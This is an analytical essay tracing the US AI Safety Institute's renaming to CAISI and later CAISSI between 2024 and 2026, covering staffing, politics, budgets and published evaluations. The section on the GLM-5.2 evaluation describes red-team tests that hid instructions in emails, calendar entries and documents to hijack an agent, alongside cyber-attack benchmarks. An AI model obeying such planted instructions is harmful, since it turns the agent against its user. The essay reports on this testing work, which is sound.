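On 20 November 2024 the institute launched a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They would develop tests together, assess national security risks and attack models to find weaknesses. The taskforce covered nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, conventional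 military uses, and threats to critical infrastructure.

This arrangement made good use of a small staff. A NIST computer scientist may know how to get a model to answer a dangerous question but not whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon. An Energy Department laboratory has people who can judge that, and some of the information they need is secret. With the taskforce, the institute had also adopted a national security focus two months before Trump took office, so that focus alone is not evidence of his influence.

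### January to June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order soon after his inauguration on 20 January. The revocation removed the responsibilities that the department had set up the institute to support, but it did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. A few days later Trump issued his own directive, which ExecutiveGov describes as an order to remove barriers to US leadership in AI. Work also began on an AI Action Plan. Neither order settled what would happen to AISI.

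Kelly then left the institute on 5 February, which left its direction open, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Laurie Locascio had already stepped down as head of NIST at the start of the year to run a private standards organization. No public account suggests that Trump dismissed either of them, so this was not politicization, though it gave the administration two important vacancies. NIST still had few permanent leaders in June, when it introduced an acting director and seven other officials in new roles, six of whom had "acting" in their titles, in a presentation to its advisers (NIST, 2025).

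In mid-February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The institute's staff had not been invited, according to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) and *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Vance's speech did not require anyone at NIST to change their work, but it was a signal to anyone planning the institute's next project.

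The most serious threat to AISI came from a government-wide personnel rule. New federal employees are on probation, typically for a year, and during that time an agency can fire them much more easily. In a memo on the first day of Trump's term, OPM suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. Nearly everyone at AISI was on probation because the institute was so new, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) calls the memo "an existential threat" to it. OPM later added a paragraph saying that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone.

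On 19 February Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had already received verbal notice, although officials had not decided how many would go. Axios wrongly predicted that the cuts would gut the institute, and Meyer wrongly thought it was "effectively done for". On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about 15 percent of the number Axios had reported. None were technical staff, and more than half worked on subsidies and research for the semiconductor industry.

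Axios credited the institute's escape to pressure from Congress, support from technology companies and the technical skills of its staff. This fits David Lewis's argument that presidents are more careful with agencies whose work is hard to replace, though the evidence is thin because no official explained the decision. It is also unclear whether anyone had targeted AISI specifically, because a rule for dismissing probationary employees affects the newest offices most, whatever they work on. Such a threat can change an office even if nobody is fired, since engineers with offers from private companies may leave before the outcome is known.

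Whitford (2025) reports in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April, Trump's order to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners. Press reports also described new agreements for those partners that left out earlier language about safety and fairness. This change may matter more than a speech, because partners use the agreements to decide what work to propose, but it does not show which projects, if any, NIST stopped.

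In late May the administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Five days after that report, on 3 June, Lutnick announced it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No public account explains who removed "safety" from the name at a late stage, or why.

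### The founding documents and the June statement

The middle column below combines the 2023 announcement with the 2024 vision, testing agreements and taskforce. The right-hand column uses Lutnick's statement and the center's six tasks, as MeriTalk quotes them.

| | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, 3 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust; evaluate the most advanced models | Evaluate and enhance US innovation in commercial AI while keeping systems secure |
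| Risks named | Nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber, infrastructure and military risks; also AI's "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; also backdoors and foreign influence |
| Relation to industry | Voluntary testing agreements; feedback to companies on safety; partners from industry, universities and civil society | Voluntary testing agreements; help with voluntary standards; industry's main point of contact in government |
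| Foreign systems | No task of testing them; concern that adversaries might misuse American technology | Test adversaries' systems; assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition |
| International role | Align work with institutes in allied countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; ensure US dominance of AI standards |
| Words dropped | Safety, trust, civil society, AI-generated content | None of these in the six tasks |
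| Words kept | Standards, security, testing, evaluation, guidelines | The same |

Three of the center's six tasks continued AISI's existing work: writing guidelines with the rest of NIST, testing models under voluntary agreements, and developing evaluations with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. A fourth task, assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, extended that work to new subjects. Looking for backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems was new as a stated task.

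The sixth task, representing the United States abroad, also changed. AISI had tried to align its methods with those of allies, but Lutnick wanted the center to defend American companies against foreign rules, which could include those allies' rules. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* calls the international focus new, but it also reports that AISI had talked with allied governments about a level playing field for companies, so the old institute was already promoting American commercial interests to some extent. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* makes a similar concession, though it accuses the new center of preferring "capture" to collaboration.

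The word "demonstrable" may be the most important change in the list of risks. A tester can show that a model helps a novice write malicious code by giving the same task to people with and without the model. The risk that a future system will escape human control is much harder to demonstrate, because that system doesn't exist yet. A strict manager could use the word to turn down research on that risk, while a more generous one could accept any laboratory result as a demonstration. The absence of nuclear risks probably matters less, because the three dangers Lutnick named were only examples.

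Lutnick justified the change by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint is hard to defend as a description of AISI, which could not regulate anyone and whose tests were voluntary for companies. It makes more sense as a comment on Biden's AI policy in general. Paulo Carvão, a technology policy researcher at Harvard, pointed out in *From safety to secure innovation*, written the day after the announcement, that Lutnick promised to free innovators from national security standards and, in the next sentence, to hold their systems to them.

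At his confirmation hearing in January, Lutnick had already praised NIST's scientists and called for a "light-touch" approach in which the world would follow American standards. The June statement contains much the same idea, so it may reflect his own views as much as the president's. NIST told its advisers that Lutnick had acted "under the direction of President Trump", but this is poor evidence that the White House made the decision. Any secretary would extend that courtesy, and the department had used nearly the same phrase about Biden in 2023.

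### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. According to 80,000 Hours, its main staff writer was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent five months in the White House. Ball had already written about the institute. His essay describing the firing memo as an existential threat first appeared on his blog in March.

The plan gave the center several tasks that expanded on Lutnick's statement. The center was to work with AI companies to evaluate their advanced models for national security risks, and to look for security flaws and hostile influence in adversaries' systems. It was also to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post, counts 17 assignments, though the total depends on how finely one divides them.

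Under the plan, the center was to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a program on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model, and control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Researchers usually call both of these AI safety. The plan avoided that term, but the task suggests that the administration had not lost interest in the subject.

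But the plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. It recommended that NIST's consortium work with industry on a science of measurement that would "promote the development of AI", which FedScoop interprets as part of a continuing move away from safety. Like Lutnick's statement, the plan provided no funding. An agency can treat such an assignment as urgent or give it low priority.

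### A new set of priorities, or the same work

A month after the renaming, Carvão had become more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025), he and two Harvard students, Yashiro and Jeloka, argue that the administration had moved from reducing long-term risks to pursuing speed and global competitiveness. In their view, security covers technical and operational problems that are fairly easy to measure, while safety implies a wider commitment to prevent harm, including harm that appears slowly or that nobody has yet seen.

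Their best evidence is a submission that OpenAI sent to the White House in March 2025, which proposed "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" to the federal government. In June, Lutnick described the center as industry's primary point of contact. The similarity suggests that the department had listened to OpenAI, but does not prove it. Many companies would like to deal with just one office, and a secretary who wanted their cooperation could have thought of this without help.

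Carvão and colleagues also analyzed 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan. About 41 percent of the submissions from large technology companies favored faster development, while close to 94 percent of those from civil society stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. These figures show that the administration's approach was closer to what some companies wanted than to what civil society groups did. They provide little evidence about the center, because its scientists could have kept running the same tests whatever the commenters thought.

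Other observers saw mostly continuity. FedScoop reported in June that the administration was maintaining the institute's core responsibilities and listed them among several Biden-era activities that Trump had kept. The draft press release from May supports this, since officials had apparently been ready to give the institute the same work under a name that included "safety". Even Carvão had written in June that the new center retained some of the old objectives, and he called the emphasis on standards reassuring.

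The strongest evidence for continuity is that testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks began before Trump took office and continued afterward. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said that both AISI and the UK institute had tested the model before release. The TRAINS taskforce also continued after the renaming and later added members. If the administration had wanted to end this work, it could have let the probationary firings go ahead in February.

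Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the institute's job. Its stated work on biological weapons changed little in June 2025, but the new tasks left out much of what had made it useful to people worried about biased hiring software or faked videos. In March 2024, Kelly had described labeling AI-generated content as a focus, and Lutnick did not mention it. Some of the narrowing had probably begun before Trump took office, though, because AISI's most prominent projects in its last months under Biden were the testing agreements and the taskforce.

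Both readings also depend heavily on announcements. A press release can show what a secretary wanted people to think the center would do, but an administration that planned to deprive the center of resources could have issued the same six tasks. In May, when Trump was proposing to cut NIST's resources, Axios suggested that the resources he put into the agency would be a better indicator than the center's name.

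### The UK institute's new name

Britain offers a rough check on whether the change required a new president. The UK government announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026). Ministers had created it without legislation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, so it was about as easy to change as its US counterpart. Keir Starmer had been prime minister for seven months when it was renamed. If he could drop "safety" without an election to prompt him, a change of this kind did not require Trump's victory.

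Britain makes a poor control group, though, because its ministers were watching American politics too. They renamed the institute after Trump's inauguration, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Three days was probably too short to plan a new name and remit in response to the speech, but ministers had known since November that Trump would be president. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that they may have wanted to bring their message into line with their American allies. If so, Trump's election helped cause both changes. Like the Trump administration, Starmer's Labour government had also inherited its institute from the opposing party, in its case the Conservatives.

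*Position* (2026), a paper on verifying claims about AI safety, offers another explanation, that the two renamings had independent causes but both moved the main public concern away from testing for catastrophic risks before release. It cites the names of the international summits, which changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. This pattern is suggestive, but France hosted the 2025 summit, and summit organizers also respond to American politics.

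The renaming of the UK institute led to a similar dispute over whether its work had changed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* finds that the institute's fundamental objectives stayed the same. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that the government had removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, including those to national security. The US institute similarly kept its biological and cyber testing but dropped its work on fairness.

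The shift in Lutnick's statement from safety in general to national security also happened in Britain, so it is weak evidence of Trump's personal influence. British ministers did not put "innovation" in their institute's new name. The American center's instructions to resist foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards have no counterpart in the accounts of the British change, and they match what Trump and Lutnick had been saying since January. A different president would have been least likely to make these changes.

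The removal of "safety" from the institute's name is weaker evidence, because a bill to do the same had support from both parties in the previous Congress, which ended before Trump took office. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in February 2025 that he would reintroduce the bill, which would rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

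## The renamed center from June 2025 to December 2026

In the eighteen months after Howard Lutnick renamed AISI, the center published enough work to compare with his announcement. In that time it also lost two directors, reportedly paused its public reports on the administration's instructions, and changed its name again.

### What the center published

NIST's list of the center's main announcements goes back to AISI's last months under Joe Biden. The table sorts the list's entries by type and adds details from earlier agreements and from slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March 2026.

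| Type of work | AISI, to January 2025 | The center, June 2025 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published model tests | American models before release, jointly with the UK institute | Five reports on Chinese models: two on DeepSeek's, two on Z.ai's, one on Moonshot AI's |
| Work with US developers | Testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Testing agreements with at least three leading companies |
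| Guidance | Draft guidelines on misuse of powerful models; research on hijacking AI agents | Documents on benchmarks, statistics, monitoring after release, incidents, and how much AI improves people's abilities |
| Standards | No separate project on the list | An initiative on AI agents that are secure and can work together |
| Government partners | The TRAINS taskforce | The same taskforce; an agreement on testing AI that agencies buy |
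| Foreign partners | First meeting of a network of AI institutes | Further meetings and joint recommendations |

The published tests changed most. AISI and the UK institute had tested American models before release and reported the results. Since June 2025, every model evaluation on NIST's list has been of a Chinese model, and the center has included American models only for comparison.

This probably exaggerates how far the center turned away from American companies. Its agreements let it share results with developers in confidence so that they can improve their safeguards, and outsiders never see that work. The center needs no agreement to test and write about a Chinese model that anyone can download. It also had much more to test than under Biden, because DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention only in January 2025, the month he left office. A Democratic administration might well have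 wanted them tested too.

The guidance changed less. AISI's last major document was a second draft of guidelines on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. The center continued the same numbered series, but its next three documents dealt mostly with measurement. The first covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by software. The center took comments on it until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In the second, the center argues that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for interpreting scores. For example, if an AI model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its score on those questions is exactly 80 percent, but its accuracy on all similar questions could easily be 8 points higher or lower. The third collects what practitioners and researchers know about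 monitoring AI systems after release.

A measurement agency could have written these documents under any president. But they place fewer demands on companies than AISI's misuse guidelines did, because an evaluator can follow them without anyone changing a product.

The center has made less progress on standards. Its main project concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It asked the public how to secure them and received about 400 responses, but in March 2026 it was still planning guidelines.

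Work with other countries continued, although Lutnick had told the center to guard against foreign regulation. AISI had helped convene the first meeting of a network of AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the center hosted the network's members in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, to compare methods of automated testing, according to NIST. By early 2026 the group was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST's list has no entry devoted to fighting a foreign regulation, so on the public record that task has produced less than the work with other countries.

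### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company founded in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It is an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The center finished testing it on 8 July and described the work in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

The center's staff downloaded Z.ai's model and ran it on the center's cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. They used the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its customers. To check for mistakes in their setup, they reproduced two of the company's published results. They reached the American models through cloud services. For the tests of ability, they used versions of those models without the filters that companies add around them, because a refusal would hide what a model can do.

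They ran nine benchmarks of ability. These are the scores on six of them, in percent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
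| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software problems | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve hard high school mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, a model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Progress is measured with 16 markers, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the share of all available markers the model reaches.

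The Chinese model kept up on the science and mathematics tests in the table, but all four models scored above 90 percent on those, which left little room for differences. On FrontierScience, a harder science test, it scored 74.5 percent, compared with 79 to 83 percent for the American models. It fell far behind on hacking and on PortBench. The PortBench result is especially useful because the center wrote the test and keeps it private, so a developer is unlikely to have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On its own private software test, the center found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

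To put models on a single scale, the center used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one should succeed about 91 percent of the time. The center rated GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.2 overall, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On hacking alone, the center rated it close to Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

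The staff also tested whether they could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that it would read. From 31 publicly known attacks, they used separate practice cases to pick the strongest for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. None of these attacks worked on GLM-5.2. They then used software that kept inventing new attacks, and the model resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

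The model's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same skills but state no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The graders assessed compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some of those answers could have been wrong. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its tendency to refuse, so these figures are a minimum for how easily people could misuse this one.

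The report was too favorable to GLM-5.2 to suit a political appointee who wanted to disparage a Chinese product. The center judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found that it resisted hijacking better than its Chinese rivals. The center also published scores from its own tests of three American models for comparison. These results don't rule out political influence over which models the center tests, but the method looks like ordinary technical work, and the center published enough detail for others to repeat much of it.

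### Priorities and partners in 2026

The slides for NIST's advisory committee list five focus areas for the center:

- support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shape conditions abroad to support the adoption of American AI
- track strategic competition with China on AI
- support the secure deployment of American AI
- protect American AI from adversaries

The areas do not include safety or any direct mention of dangerous capabilities. The first three are about commerce and competition, a stronger emphasis than in Lutnick's six tasks. But in the same presentation, NIST describes tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, as well as the TRAINS taskforce, which the center still chaired and which had much the same members as under Biden. In March 2026, the center's stated priorities differed more from AISI's than its testing did.

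Some planned work did follow the new priorities. The center was preparing guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A Chinese company could use distillation to copy some of an American model's abilities cheaply, so preventing it serves both national security and the American company's profits. NIST was also planning security standards for AI data centers, with the center's participation.

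The center had memorandums of understanding with three leading AI companies in March, presumably OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had all signed under Biden. The companies gave the center access to their models and waived their terms of service so that its staff could try to bypass the safeguards.

By May the center also had agreements with Google and Microsoft. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department that month removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The xAI agreement was probably a revision of the earlier one, while the other two appear to have been new. Removing the section does not cancel the agreements, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the companies promised or whether the terms had changed.

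A second group of agreements gave the center access to private tests and data. The partners in these agreements included the research organization RAND, the company Scale AI, several universities, and two nonprofits that study dangerous capabilities in AI, METR and SecureBio. The center later added an agreement with OpenMined, another nonprofit. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI products for federal agencies.

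NIST changed the purpose of the consortium it had assembled for AISI. The consortium had more than 290 members in March, slightly more than in 2024. NIST then announced that the consortium would concentrate on AI innovation and adoption, with six groups working on measurement and evaluation. Members who had joined to work on safety could probably continue some of the same research, since most safety tests are also evaluations, but they would have to explain it differently.

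### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Citing press reports, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Lutnick that "many believe" this antipathy was the reason. Neither account quotes an official confirming that motive.

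The explanation is plausible because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier that year it had designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials might also have worried about a director judging a former employer's models. That would be a fair concern about almost anyone with experience at a leading AI company, but they could have raised it before hiring Burns. If the reported reason is right, the White House put a political quarrel ahead of expertise in choosing the center's leader, which is politicization even without a new appointed post.

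Chris Fall took over but resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter describes Fall as resigning but later groups him with Burns as someone the White House reportedly ousted. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been acting head of the center since Fall left. In August, Khanna cited reports that a permanent nominee was several weeks away. There was still none in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

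Three months is very short even for a political appointee. In Lewis's data on George W. Bush's administration, Senate-confirmed bureau chiefs had served 20 months on average. But the center released two evaluations in the month Fall resigned, so the turnover did not stop its routine work. Any harm to planning would take longer to appear. The Associated Press also mentions departures from the center but doesn't give a number. In an office this small, losing a few experienced testers could matter more than a change of director.

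### The center's own money

The center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. NIST received the same amount to set up AISI in fiscal year 2024. The center has since taken on more tasks, but its funding has not kept up with inflation.

This figure covers only the center. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has its own AI program, which includes research on deepfakes and AI standards, and other parts of the agency use AI in their research. NIST's total AI funding would therefore overstate the funding available to the center.

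In 2025, Axios suggested judging the center by its resources instead of its name. By that measure, the administration has kept the center running without making it a priority. Congress sets the final budget, however, so flat funding could also mean that Congress, more than the administration, has protected the center.

### The pause in public reports

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It calls for companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. Trump also told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd.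 The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. All of this overlapped heavily with the center's existing work.

A week later, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary identifies one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office is part of the White House. If that is accurate, a White House official decided what a unit of the Commerce Department could publish, which is centralization in Moe's sense. Giving the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA is different, because it moved authority from one agency to others.

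The case for caution was reasonable. Officials increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed public account of a model's abilities might help attackers choose which model to use. The center was also expected to keep testing models internally. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, the *Journal* reported. Asked about the dispute, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

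Some objections came from the president's own party. On 30 June Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center resume publishing as much as possible. He supported the NSA's involvement but wanted it and the center to work together. He argued that the center's public findings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them.

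The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), less than three weeks after Budd's letter. Budd may have changed officials' minds, or the pause may have been as temporary as the *Journal* had described.

Six days later the center and the UK institute released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's. The report gave a good deal of detail, even though the center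 was supposedly forbidden to publish.

A third report followed on 17 September, covering Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic's study of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, between the second and third of these reports. He asked what justified removing the center's leaders, taking down the information about company agreements and blocking reports. He also asked how the department would deal with the risks from powerful Chinese models while the center had no permanent director, and requested answers by 1 September.

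His most specific complaint was that the center had stopped publishing on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. The center had covered this in its 2025 work on DeepSeek, but not in its GLM-5.2 report, which deals with ability, hijacking and safeguards, or its Kimi K3 report, which deals only with hacking. The omission is strange if the White House was steering the center toward the president's agenda, because Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such studies. However, the plan called for them only "as appropriate", and a small staff may have put hacking first.

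The dates also complicate the Associated Press story of 8 November, which said that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center had released three evaluations between the reported pause and that story. According to NSA (2026), it also issued advice in October, with the NSA, CISA and others, on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft, which the center published on 24 November and opened for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much an AI system's help improves what people can do. Guidance on measuring it fits Lutnick's focus on "demonstrable risks", but would have been just as useful to AISI's scientists.

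The claim of a complete halt is therefore wrong, though a narrower halt may have continued. NIST's list includes no evaluation devoted to an American model published by the center since June 2025. The list would look the same whether officials blocked reports on American models in June 2026 or the center never planned any. The center's staff and the companies whose models they tested could settle the question.

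### The second new name

The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump's September order on the term "Super Intelligence". It published its GLM-5.3 report as CAISI on 17 September, and the NSA was using the new name by mid-October.

The center's assigned work barely changed. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists essentially the same six tasks that Lutnick gave the center in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST also left "Department of Defense" in the list of partners, a year after Trump had authorized the name "Department of War".

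The second renaming is even weaker evidence of a plan for the center than the first, because Trump's order changed vocabulary throughout the government. In 2025, Lutnick published new tasks along with the new name.

### Reporting to the White House

The more important change that autumn may have been informal. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not identify. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

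An informal arrangement of this kind would need no executive order and might leave no public record. The center would remain in NIST, with Raman as acting head and its budget unchanged, but its staff would learn to check important decisions with someone else. The arrangement could also be as minor as a weekly telephone call. The evidence consists of two anonymous sources and no document, so it is fairly credible that the request was made, but its effect is unknown.

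Critics fear that the White House could change or soften findings on serious subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. The June pause makes this worry more concrete, since White House officials had reportedly already intervened in what the center published.

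Other people think, also plausibly, that being closer to Trump could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. An office with $10 million a year has little influence over other agencies by itself, and the June order had given part of the center's natural role to the NSA. If a White House office wanted the center's results, larger agencies would have more reason to cooperate with the center. The arrangement also fits Rudalevige's finding that presidents centralize more when a policy is new and involves several departments.

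The critics could have the same concern even if the center had never been independent. The commerce secretary and NIST's director could always tell it what to do, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its protection came mainly from habit, because NIST's scientists normally publish their measurements and the department's leaders let them. An informal call from the White House could weaken that habit without breaking any rule.

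The critics would have less to worry about if the center evaluated an American model from a company close to the administration and published serious flaws. A larger budget request would support the more hopeful view. As far as the public record shows, neither had happened by early December 2026.

### The Super Intelligence Force

When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House replied with a statement about other bodies. It said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. The force is probably the Super Intelligence Task Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

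The White House did not describe any role for the center in the force, or say whether the force was the office the center's staff were reporting to. The two are separate, despite their similar names. The center is a small testing office inside NIST, and it existed for nearly three years before Trump set up the force. If the force coordinates policy across the government, it will need someone to test models, and the center could do that. The NSA could do it too, and has far more money and access to secrets.

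In September, Trump asked AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact. He called for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The center has the agreements and test equipment to do some of this monitoring, but a company can refuse to cooperate without legal penalty, as it could with AISI.

### Bills to establish the center in law

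Congress could settle some of these questions by writing the center into a statute. The House bill that would require NIST to establish the center under its 2025 name had evidently not become law by autumn 2026. If it had, the center's legal name would still be CAISI, because Trump's September order does not change names set by statute. Congress also never adopted the name in Representative Jay Obernolte's earlier proposal.

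A statute would stop a future secretary from abolishing the center by press release. It would do less to prevent a repeat of the events of 2026, because the president could still remove a director, the White House could still ask for informal reports, and Congress could still provide only $10 million. To prevent another pause like the one in June, Congress would have to require the center to publish its evaluations and specify in the law which findings the center may keep secret.
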